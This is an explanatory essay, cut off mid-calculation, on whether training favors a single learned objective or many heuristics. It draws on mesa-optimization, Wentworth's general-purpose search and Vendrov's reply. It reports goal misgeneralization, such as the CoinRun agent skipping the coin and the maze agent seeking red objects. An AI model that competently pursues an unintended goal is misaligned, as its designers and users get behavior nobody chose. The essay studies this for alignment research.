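# Whether simplicity biases in training favor one compact objective over a bag of heuristics

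## What the question is and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on examples and gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well. The score depends only on the outputs, not on the computation that produces them. To predict what a trained network will do in a new situation, we therefore have to ask what sort of computation training tends to produce.

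In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, one form of this question is whether a network trained to choose actions ends up with a single goal that it reasons from everywhere or with a large collection of separate habits. Much of the argument is about simplicity. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that networks tend to fit their data with relatively simple functions, and some alignment researchers think that a single goal is the simplest way to behave well. Whether training therefore favors a single goal depends on what "simple" means and on how training works.

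### How training picks one solution out of many

Training starts from random parameters and a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the desired ones on the training data. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter: whether a small increase in that parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill, works out the slopes again, and repeats this many times. In symbols,

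$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all parameters, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the examples, hence the usual name, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In reinforcement learning the network receives a reward for its actions in place of a list of correct answers, but the parameters still move in small steps toward whatever scores better.

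Two parameter settings that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if their outputs differ elsewhere. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a simple example in which the data points fall on a straight line and the model is a polynomial with far more terms than a line needs. Suppose there are ten points and the polynomial has terms up to $x^{15}$. The straight line fits the points exactly, and so does the line plus any multiple of $(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_{10})$, because that product is zero at every data point, however much it varies between them. The data alone therefore don't determine which of these curves the model learns.

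When several solutions fit the data equally well, something other than the data has to decide between them. Wilson adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. Training then selects the straight line, but more complicated curves remain available if they are needed to fit the data. An inductive bias is whatever makes training prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward solutions that are simple by some stated measure.

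Real networks have at least as much freedom as the polynomial. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. Ordinary image networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted those too and did well on new images. So these networks can fit data by pure memorization, yet training on real data finds something better. When Zhang's group switched off the standard methods for discouraging complicated solutions, accuracy on new images fell only slightly. Most of the bias is therefore implicit in the architecture and the training procedure, rather than written into the loss as a penalty. This makes it much harder to say what the bias favors.

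### Heuristics and objectives

A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that a trained model implements. A heuristic is a rule, such as "brake when the car ahead brakes", for choosing a good action in a limited range of situations without working out the action's consequences. A bag of heuristics is a policy made of many such rules, each triggered by its own context, with no common goal.

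Researchers who study language models also use the phrase. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four language models that do simple arithmetic. In one of them, Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic, and most of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern in the numbers. One becomes active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the score of every answer in that range. On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, so 158 gets the highest score. The model does not carry and borrow as a schoolchild would, and it has not memorized the answers. Arithmetic involves no choice of action, so the finding does not bear directly on goals, but it shows that gradient descent can build a competent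 skill out of many narrow rules even when a short general procedure exists.

A compact objective is a single, briefly stated goal that is represented in the model and that the model's reasoning serves in every context. To act on it, the model needs general-purpose search, a procedure that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for reaching it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches for actions scoring well on an objective it represents. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the model is an optimizer one level below the training procedure, which is also an optimizer. Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from behavior alone. For example, a bottle cap keeps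 water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search.

A model could also fit neither kind. For example, it could search for plans in every context but have a different goal in each.

In an invented example, a delivery robot works in a grid town of 1,000 junctions. At each junction it must be able to choose one of four directions for any destination, so a situation consists of where the robot is and where the parcel has to go. A few streets are missing from the grid, so heading straight for the destination sometimes leads to a dead end. One possible network uses a great many rules of the form "at this junction, for destinations over there, go east". Another holds a map of the town and a single objective, to reach the parcel's address by the shortest route, and searches the map for that route at each junction.

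### The same behavior in training, different behavior afterwards

Suppose both networks make every training delivery correctly, turning the same way at the same junctions. Their loss is then the same, and nothing in the data favors either. If the town then closes a bridge, the rules that used to send the robot across it still do. The network that searches can find another route, provided its map shows the closure.

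A policy that searches for a plan carries a different risk, because its objective may be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze in which every door seen in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates two ways a policy can fail outside its training conditions. It may act incompetently (capability misgeneralization), or it may competently advance a goal that nobody intended (goal misgeneralization). As a rough guide, a bag of heuristics would probably fail more often through incompetence, and a compact objective more often through competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

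The remedies also differ. A policy that plans with a better model of the world will make fewer incompetent mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more effectively. This is the practical reason to care which kind of policy training produces. In one case from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent kept following a guide that took the wrong path and collected negative reward, even though doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

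*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration that success in training does not settle how an agent will behave later. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at the game. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The experiment does not show which kind of policy the agent had. "Get to the end of the level" could be an objective that the network represents and plans toward, or it could be little more than a habit of moving right. Langosco and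 colleagues define goals by how the agent appears to behave, which suits their purpose but cannot distinguish these cases.

Ordinary predictors show the same openness as agents. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents it in medical imaging, clinical risk and several other fields: models with equally strong test results in the training domain behaved very differently once conditions changed.

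Bad behavior in new conditions is not a reliable guide to the mechanism either. The delivery robot has a real counterpart in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, a street network of 4,580 intersections. Nearly every turn the models produced was legal. But the street map that the group reconstructed from those turns contained impossible streets, and the models' navigation broke down when they were forced to take detours. The group concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

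Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of these models and did find a faithful map of the intersections and the streets between them, along with a signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed that signal, the turns stayed legal but the model became much worse at reaching distant destinations. They traced the model's failures to overlap among its internal representations of different intersections, which can make it lose track of where it is. Strengthening the signal for its true position made illegal turns less likely. The study covered a single model with a narrow task, and it did not set out to classify that model as a bag of heuristics or a search for routes. Still, two careful groups drew opposite conclusions about the model's map, and the later one had the advantage of examining the mechanism directly.

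### Measures of simplicity

If both kinds of policy fit the training data equally well, the inductive bias determines which one training produces. People on several sides of the argument describe that bias as a preference for simplicity, but they do not all mean the same thing by "simplicity".

The description length of a behavior is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it in a chosen language. The choice of language matters because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a hypothesis that is short in one encoding can be long in another. Parameter simplicity concerns how few of a network's parameters an algorithm needs. Carlsmith often uses this measure in his report *Scheming AIs* because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate, whereas description length requires imagining the network rewritten as a program.

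Parameter-space volume is the share of all parameter settings that produce a given function. Random parameters would often produce a function with a large share. Weight norm is the overall size of the parameters, commonly measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Time cost is the number of computing steps a policy needs before it acts. It is hardly simplicity in the everyday sense, but a bias toward quick computation would also be an inductive bias, and it might work against a bias toward simplicity.

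These measures can rank the same two solutions differently. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while a description of the schoolbook method of multiplication fits on a page. But the table gives an answer in one look-up, and the method takes many steps. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect a penalty on description length to favor models that search, and a penalty on computing time to favor heuristics worked out in advance.

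Parameter count and weight norm can also rank solutions differently. Suppose a model receives the same sensor reading on four inputs and must output four times that reading. It can put a weight of 4 on one input and ignore the rest, or put a weight of 1 on each. The first solution is simpler by parameter count, using one parameter instead of four, but its norm is 4 and the second's is 2. Both fit the training data perfectly, but their outputs differ if one of the sensors breaks. In linear models like this one, SgD started from zero weights provably settles on the solution with the smallest norm, which here puts equal weight on all four inputs. That proof does not cover deep networks.

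### Where the views part

Some writers argue that one objective plus general-purpose search is the shortest description of good behavior across many situations, so training should tend to select it. Others answer that training favors heuristics, because a network has limited computation and gradient descent builds it in small steps. A third view accepts the pressure toward compression but denies that it produces a single goal, because heuristics can share knowledge, such as a map of a town, while serving different ends. The disagreement is about which kind of simplicity gradient descent favors, when networks replace many rules with one procedure, and whether separate goals within one model merge.

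## The case that one objective is the shortest description of good behavior

The standard statement of this argument takes up only a few paragraphs of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The argument has the following steps.

1. In some tasks, only a very complex policy performs well.
2. Training generally favors learned algorithms of lower complexity.
3. Other things being equal, training will therefore favor a highly compressed version of the complex policy over one that spells it out case by case.
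4. A search procedure plus an objective is such a compressed version. The network does not have to store what to do in each case, only how to work it out.
5. If the network can pick out the important features of its surroundings while it runs, it does not have to store those either, and it can be shorter still.

Other things being equal, training on complex tasks should therefore tend to produce a mesa-optimizer. But computing time is not equal, since working out an answer takes more of it than looking one up.

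The argument also applies only to some tasks. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so step 1 fails there. A classifier trained on random labels has no regularity to exploit, so no description of the correct answers is much shorter than the full list. The argument fits chess, Go and shogi better. They have far too many positions to list, but one strategy works well in all of them, which is to look ahead through the possible moves and use heuristics to pick out the promising ones. Hubinger and colleagues expect compression to matter most in tasks like these, where the details vary widely but the overall structure stays the same.

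### The delivery robot in bits

The delivery robot shows how large the saving can be. Choosing among four directions takes two bits, so a table with an entry for every pair of position and destination takes

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits.}$$

The planner needs a map and a program. The map can use four bits per junction, one for each direction, to record whether a street leaves that way, which comes to 4,000 bits. Suppose the route-finding program, including the instruction to take the shortest route to the parcel's address, takes another 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of code. The total is 14,000 bits, and the table is about 143 times as long. The program's length is a guess, but even if it were ten times longer, the table would be about 19 times as long as the planner. The gap widens as the town grows, because the map grows in proportion to the number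 of junctions and the table grows with the square of that number. For 10,000 junctions, the table takes 200 million bits and the planner takes 50,000.

A full table is the weakest alternative, though. A bag of heuristics could exploit the grid with a rule such as "head toward the destination", which might take a few hundred bits, plus a list of exceptions for the missing streets. Each exception needs about 20 bits to identify one pair of junctions out of a million and 2 bits for the correct turn. If the rule fails in 20,000 situations, the list takes 440,000 bits, and the planner is still far shorter. If it fails in only 500, the list takes 11,000 bits, and the rule with its exceptions is shorter than the planner. So whether search gives the shortest description depends on how irregular the town is. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that a mesa-optimizer is one example of a compressed policy.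 They do not show that it is shorter than other compressed policies, which is also needed to conclude that training will select it.

### What training would have to prefer

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives step 2 some support. It treats learning as sending the training data in as few bits as possible, in a message with two parts, a hypothesis and whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. A more complex hypothesis makes the whole message shorter only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks given more data shifted from relying on simple shortcuts to relying on more complex features, in the order the theory predicts.

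Sending the robot's correct turns one by one takes two bits per situation, while sending the planner takes 14,000 bits however many situations there are. The planner is therefore the shorter description only when the training data contains more than 7,000 distinct situations. When data is scarce, a bias toward compression can favor a list of turns over search.

There is a difficulty in applying such results to the choice between a table and a planner. If the table covers all million situations correctly, it gives the same answer as the planner in every one of them. As functions the two are identical, so the description length of their behavior is the same. A preference for simple functions therefore cannot decide between them. Step 2 has to mean that training prefers a simple algorithm inside the network, which is a stronger claim than most tests of simplicity bias can support. (The preference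 for simple functions does matter when the training data covers only some of the situations, because the planner and a partly filled table then differ on the rest.)

One pressure that Hubinger and colleagues list, the network's fixed size, does act on the algorithm directly. A network with room for only a million bits cannot store a table of two million bits, so it has to compress to perform well. This pressure weakens as networks grow, and modern networks can memorize a great deal.

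Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case with no variety in the training data. A network has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, while a general program for solving mazes is fairly short. For example, a path with 50,000 left-or-right choices takes 50,000 bits to list, while a maze-solving program might take 10,000. The network receives the maze as its input, so unlike the robot it does not need to store a map. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might find the general program, and the network could then solve every maze after seeing only one. But ordinary training would have to prefer the shorter program even though the memorized path already scores perfectly, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is less clear how far this happens with realistic training methods.

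### A toy model of varied situations

Their other main argument does not rely on simplicity. It starts from the fact that a good action has to come from somewhere, and that two processes can do the work of selecting it. Training can select parameters that already produce the right response, or the trained network can search for the right response when the situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues measure the amount of selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. (These are bits of selection, not the bits of storage in the robot calculation.)

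Training has to spread its selection over all the situations that the network will meet, while a network that searches can direct all of its own selection at the situation in front of it. The model expresses the trade-off as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

where the symbols have the following meanings:

- $N$ is the number of different situations.
- $P$ is the total number of bits of selection that training can apply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
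- $x$ is the number of bits that the trained network contributes in each situation by searching.
- $f(x)$ is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search.
- $x^*$ is the value of $x$ that makes the whole expression as large as possible.

Training uses $f(x)$ bits to produce the search ability, which leaves $P - f(x)$ bits for tuning the network's responses. It has to divide these among $N$ situations, which gives the fraction in the formula. Adding $x$ gives the total selection behind each action.

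To find the maximum, set the slope of the expression with respect to $x$ to zero:

$$1 - \frac{f'(x)}{N} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f'(x) = N.$$

Here $f'(x)$ is the number of extra bits of training needed for one more bit of search. The best policy adds search until $f'(x)$ reaches $N$, because $N$ bits of training could instead add one more bit of tuning in every situation.

Suppose that $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. Then $f'(x) = 2x$, and the best value is $x = N/2$. Training cannot use more than $P$, so $x^2$ cannot exceed 10,000 and $x$ cannot exceed 100.

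| Situations ($N$) | Search per situation ($x$) | Tuning per situation | Total | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With ten situations, search adds almost nothing. With 100, it supplies 40% of the selection behind each action. With 200 or more, training uses its whole budget to build the search ($x = 100$).

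With a single situation, the formula gives $x = 0.5$, which is practically no search. The compression argument, however, predicts a general maze solver in the equivalent case of a single maze. The toy model ignores the length of the solution, so nothing in it favors replacing a memorized path that works. The compression argument therefore depends on a preference for short algorithms, while the toy model depends on a shortage of training relative to the variety of situations, and either pressure could be present without the other.

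Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second pressure with evolution. They argue that evolution had to spread its selection over a very wide range of environments, so the policies it tuned directly, such as those of plants, had to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the selecting themselves and behave in more complex ways. Hubinger and colleagues also note a difference from deep learning. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and this puts pressure on the brain's structure to be compressible. Gradient descent sets the weights directly, without this bottleneck.

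They call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that each situation needs a completely distinct policy, so tuning that helps in one situation helps in no other. This is why the formula divides by $N$. If each bit of tuning helped in ten situations, the divisor would be $N/10$, and with $f(x) = x^2$ the best amount of search would fall to a tenth of its original value. The model also assumes that the amount of optimization needed to build a search ability does not depend on $N$. They justify this by arguing that search is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment.

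In the table, $x$ grows smoothly because, with $f(x) = x^2$, a tiny amount of search takes almost no training. Suppose instead that any search requires 2,500 bits of training before it starts to work, so that $f(x) = 2{,}500 + x^2$ whenever $x$ is above zero. The best policy then contains no search up to 100 situations, and about 50 bits of search just above 100. Real search algorithms may well have such a threshold, since Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a significant part of the algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves.

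### Free parameters

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth restates the compression argument in terms of parameters. When a policy needs fewer parameters, more of the model's parameters can take any value without changing the policy. Such a policy occupies a larger volume of parameter space, so training is more likely to find it.

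Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each either 0 or 1. If a planner requires specific values for 100 of them, the other 900 can take any value, so $2^{900}$ settings produce the planner. If a bag of heuristics requires specific values for 300, only $2^{700}$ settings produce it. The planner has $2^{200}$ times as many settings, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ times as many.

Wentworth's version partly avoids the difficulty with functions, because it can count the settings that implement a planner separately from those that implement a table with the same behavior. But the illustration compares one planner with one bag of heuristics. A vast number of different bags may fit the training data, and if there were more than $2^{200}$, each of this size and no two sharing a setting, together they would occupy more of the space than the planner. The counting also assumes that gradient descent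 finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which random parameters did tend to produce more compressible functions, but treats this as only a starting point for explaining why networks generalize.

### Methods that serve many goals

Compactness alone would favor a network that does very little, so Wentworth also requires the network to be general. If the training environment contains a wide variety of problems, the network has to solve them all to perform well, and compactness then favors a few general components over many specialized ones. He gives two reasons to think a planning procedure would be among those components.

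One argument is that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finding program can first look for a route to a place on the way, such as Sacramento. This is another route-finding problem, so the same procedure can solve it with a different destination as input. Storing a separate procedure for each leg would take more space. A network that plans this way needs a procedure that accepts many different goals, even if its user only ever asks for Seattle. Wentworth calls such a procedure retargetable.

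Wentworth's other reason is that there are general methods for generating heuristics. Efficient search almost always needs heuristics, and they tend to be specialized. If a network needed a new set for every goal, a general planner would save little, because it would still contain a bag of heuristics. The best understood general method is to relax the problem, which means ignoring most of its constraints, solving the easier problem that remains and using the solution as a guide to the full one.

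In the robot's town, relaxing the problem means pretending that no streets are missing. If the destination is seven blocks east and four blocks north, the estimated distance is then 11 blocks, and the true distance is at least that. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, always extends the partial route with the smallest sum of distance already covered and estimated distance remaining, so it spends little time on streets that lead away from the destination. The same short formula gives the estimate for all million pairs of junctions, so it works for any destination.

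Wentworth thinks heuristics typically depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a crowded calendar benefits from finding a free slot before planning the rest of a shopping trip, and the same habit works for meetings, workouts and vacations. He argues that this is because different goals in the same environment are subject to the same constraints, such as limited time and money or the laws of physics. Stored solutions to common subproblems can serve many goals for the same reason.

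This also affects what kind of search to expect. People usually plan by dealing with constraints and subproblems first and filling in the details later, as does A*. Many of those who doubted that networks would learn to search were instead thinking of a procedure that generates whole plans and tests them one by one, which is hopelessly slow for any large problem.

How far heuristics are independent of goals is open to dispute. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those heuristics and its large table of solved endgames would be useless, even though the board and rules would be the same. So different goals in the same environment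 can need different heuristics, at least where very strong play depends on specialized knowledge. Route-finding is a favorable example for Wentworth because the possible destinations are much alike.

### Novel situations

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Thane Ruthenis gives an argument for generality that does not depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face problems they have never met before, so they cannot have memorized the answers. If failure is fatal, this creates a direct pressure toward generality, not only a bias. Ruthenis notes that machine learning already does something similar when it avoids repeating training examples, and suspects that selection for coping with entirely new environments produced human intelligence. Wentworth agreed that his essay had missed this point and called it very important.

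In the robot example, suppose 40 of the streets can each be open or closed on a given day, and the robot receives a list of closures every morning. That makes $2^{40}$ possible street plans, about 1.1 trillion. A table would need separate entries for every plan, and on almost any day the robot would face a plan it had never seen in training. The planner only has to mark the closures on its map. Because the table keeps making mistakes on new days and the planner does not, the loss itself favors the planner.

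This is a stronger reason to expect generality, but it points less specifically to search. A rule such as "if the street ahead is closed, try the next parallel street" also works on days the robot has never seen, without any planning. The need to handle new situations therefore counts against memorized answers, but it counts against heuristics only where they fail to generalize.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the environment could also favor search if the network has to predict people. People plan, so a network that predicts them well may need some machinery for reasoning about plans, which it could then use to make plans of its own.

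### Vendrov's reply

Shortly before Wentworth's essay appeared, Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that the compression argument is much weaker for networks with a fixed amount of computation. He allowed for exceptions such as randomized mazes, where heuristics have few regularities to exploit. In these mazes, search takes little computation by comparison, so a bias toward simplicity could lead training to favor it.

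In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov wrote that he now considered search substantially more likely, despite the computation it requires. He agreed that general methods for generating heuristics, such as relaxing a problem, are a strong reason to expect training to select something like A*. He thought recursion would be an even stronger reason, but only in recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in as input, and not in transformers. He added both arguments to the caveats in his own post.

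He still rejected the compression argument, at least for current machine learning. In his view, networks generalize because gradient descent finds solutions with a small weight norm, which need not have a short description. His concession rests on how useful a heuristic generator is rather than how few bits it takes to describe, so one can expect networks to search without accepting that training favors short programs.

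### A general procedure or one fixed goal

Even if training produces a general planning procedure, that procedure may not always serve the same goal. The term "mesa-optimizer" makes this easy to overlook because a mesa-optimizer has, by definition, both a search process and an objective. But in a footnote to the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues say they are assuming that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

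In a passage that Vendrov quotes, Wentworth draws the stronger conclusion that we can probably rule out a policy encoded as a collection of computations that different situations activate. He argues that this encoding is much less compact than explicit search plus one or more simple objectives, which leaves room for more than one objective.

The number of objectives matters little to this argument because nearly all of the compression in the robot example comes from the general procedure. Suppose that stating a goal and the conditions in which it applies takes 200 of the planner's 14,000 bits. A robot with ten goals, such as taking the shortest route on weekdays and avoiding the market on Saturdays, could use the same map and route-finding program for all of them. The nine extra goals would add 1,800 bits, for a total of 15,800. Replacing the table with a planner saves 1,986,000 bits, about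 a thousand times as much as replacing ten goals with one. A bias toward short descriptions would still favor one goal over ten if both fitted the training data, and the saving from having one goal would be larger if each goal took more bits to state.

The same distinction came up in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth had proposed making an AI system safe by finding its internal search process and directing it toward a goal we choose. A commenter described two systems he might have meant. In one, search is a subroutine that receives subgoals from other parts of the system. In the other, the whole system searches for plans that achieve one built-in goal. Wentworth said he meant roughly the first. The commenter had assumed the second and did not think the first was a mesa-optimizer, asking "what would its mesa objective be?" Wentworth answered that the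 search calls itself on subproblems, and that the goal to replace is the one in the outermost call. That identifies where a goal would be, but the system could still put a different goal there in each context.

The commenter also asked why a system with only one goal would learn general-purpose search, when gradient descent could give it heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth replied that even a single goal leads to many different subproblems. That is a good reason for the search to accept many goals as input, but not for the outermost goal to stay fixed. If anything, retargetable search is most useful to a system whose goals vary.

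People are Wentworth's main example of general-purpose search, and they fit this description. His essay opens with a colleague who had to build a prototype of an office, settle neighbors' complaints about a party and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague could work out how to do each task, and the goals came from his job. In the exchange with the commenter, Wentworth adds that most people seem to act mainly from stored habits and, when pressed, are unsure what to point their search at.

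If a simplicity bias favors a single goal, it may well favor the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more objectives agree with the intended one in training than agree with it everywhere, so some unintended objectives will probably be simpler than the intended one. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but a goal defined in terms of genes would have required an inborn model of DNA, which early humans could not observe. Goals such as finding food and avoiding pain were much shorter to specify because they relate directly to sensory input.

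## The case that limited computation and step-by-step training favor heuristics

The compression argument is based on how many bits it takes to store a policy, not how long it takes to run one. Vendrov objects to this omission in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). A program that finishes in a millisecond can have the same description length as one that would run for billions of years, but a neural network has to produce each output within a fixed number of steps.

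### Short programs can be very slow

Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, a joke sorting method that shuffles a list at random until it is in order. He suggests that it is probably the shortest sorting program. It is also a very crude form of search, because it generates candidates and tests each one against a simple objective. A list of 20 different items has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings, so at a billion shuffles a second bogosort would take about 77 years on average. Merge sort, a standard method with a longer program, needs at most 69 comparisons for the same list.

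Vendrov thinks description length seems a natural measure because human programmers select for it. Their time usually costs more than the computer's, so they look for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly. With no limit on computation, that program is usually some form of explicit search. Gradient descent instead optimizes a network's parameters to give the best approximate answer within a fixed computational budget. Vendrov pictures the network as a massively parallel computation with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Steps and memory used for search can't be used for a better direct policy, and he doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions strongly enough to compensate. He thinks the result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something else that people have no good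 intuitions about.

As Vendrov says in the comments on his essay, gradient descent holds time and memory fixed, so a network gains nothing by finishing early. If it has steps to spare, it can use them for search without any disadvantage. Limited computation is therefore a reason to expect heuristics instead of search only when the network could have used those steps to improve its answer in some other way, or when search needs more steps than the network has.

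Vendrov also defines "search" more narrowly than Wentworth, who counts any general method of solving problems. For Vendrov, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing one. He counts A* as search but not human problem-solving, in which a person might consider a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. Another commenter replied that the absence of search in this narrow sense would not matter much for alignment. This seems right, because a model that plans efficiently toward a bad goal is no safer for having considered few candidates. But efficient planning also takes steps, so the limit on computation still matters under Wentworth's definition.

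### The robot with few steps

Suppose the delivery robot's 1,000 junctions form a grid of 25 by 40, so the longest trip is at least 63 blocks. The table of turns is very fast because the robot's position picks out a row and the destination picks out the entry in that row that gives the turn. A planner can find the route in several ways, which differ greatly in how many steps must be done in sequence.

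| Method | Bits of storage | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Table of turns | 2,000,000 | about 2 |
| Search that examines one junction at a time | about 14,000 | hundreds, at most 1,000 |
| Search that updates all junctions at once | about 14,000 | at least 63 rounds |
| Search that doubles its range each round | about 14,000 | at least 6 rounds, with a billion sums in each |

The third method calculates distances outward from the destination, one block per round. The fourth starts with all pairs of junctions one block apart and joins known routes end to end, so it covers trips of 2 blocks, then 4, and reaches 64 after six rounds. It has to try all 1,000 possible midpoints for each of a million pairs.

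With unlimited steps and room for a million bits, only the planner fits. Vendrov's illustrative budget reverses the ranking, provided the network's parameters can hold two million bits. The table then fits easily, while the second and third methods need more than 50 steps and the fourth has to keep track of far more distances than 100 kilobytes can hold. A rule such as "head toward the destination", with a list of exceptions, also takes only a few steps and may need much less storage than the table.

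Limited steps also weaken the planner's storage advantage. The planner's 14,000-bit size assumes a machine that can reuse code, as a program does when it repeats a loop. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own parameters, so a search that runs through the layers needs a separate copy of the procedure for every round. With 63 copies of the 10,000-bit program, the planner takes 634,000 bits, about a third as much as the table. With 1,000 copies, it takes about 10 million bits, five times as much as the table.

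### How many steps planning needs

Real networks have more steps than Vendrov's illustration suggests. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, can carry out at most 11,662 simple operations, such as adding two numbers, in a row before it produces a piece of text. This limit isn't directly comparable with Vendrov's 50 steps, because each of his steps contains millions of operations, and adding up their results takes several simple operations in a row. Still, a town of 1,000 junctions is not obviously too large for such a model.

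Route-finding also needs fewer layers than the junction-by-junction method suggests. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a transformer can determine whether two points in a network are connected if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the network's size. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. The proof does not cover finding the best route, and it shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them.

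Other planning problems seem to need long sequences of computational steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses a series of actions with partly random outcomes. If some widely held conjectures are true, no circuit with only logarithmic depth and a reasonable number of components can solve these problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass (one run through its layers). The limit on size is essential because a shallow circuit can compute any function if it stores the correct output for every input, as in the robot's table. Such a circuit would be exponentially large.

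Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, tested what gradient descent does when a transformer has too few layers for a general procedure. They trained two-layer transformers to tell which points in a random 20-point network are connected by a path. The models were almost perfect on new random networks of the same kind, but their accuracy fell almost to zero on networks made of two separate ten-point chains. The models had apparently learned to rely on how many links each point has, because two points with many links are usually connected in a random network.

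For a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues prove that $L$ layers can handle paths of up to $3^L$ links, because each layer can triple the distance covered. Two layers can therefore handle nine links, the longest path in the ten-point chains. The models had enough layers but had not learned the procedure, which Ye and colleagues trace to the training data. Training on networks within the $3^L$ limit moves the parameters toward the general procedure, while training on networks beyond it moves them toward counting links. Both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact procedure when trained only on networks within the limit.

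This supports part of Vendrov's case. When the correct procedure needs more steps than the network can perform, gradient descent can settle on a heuristic, even for inputs that the procedure could have handled. But gradient descent can find the procedure when the network has enough steps for it, so heuristics have no general advantage. The task involved no choice of action, and the models had no goal to represent.

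### Building a planner by small improvements

A planner can fit within a network's budget and still be hard for training to reach. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. Because gradient descent moves in small steps, it needs a path from the initial parameters to the planner along which performance improves more or less steadily. A bag of heuristics has such a path, since each new rule corrects a few more turns. The planner's map, however, corrects no turns until the network also has a procedure to read it.

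A small calculation shows how this can hold a planner back. Let the correct output be 1 and let the network's output be $h + ab$, where $h$ is the strength of a direct rule, $a$ the strength of a map and $b$ the strength of the part that reads the map. With squared error as the loss,

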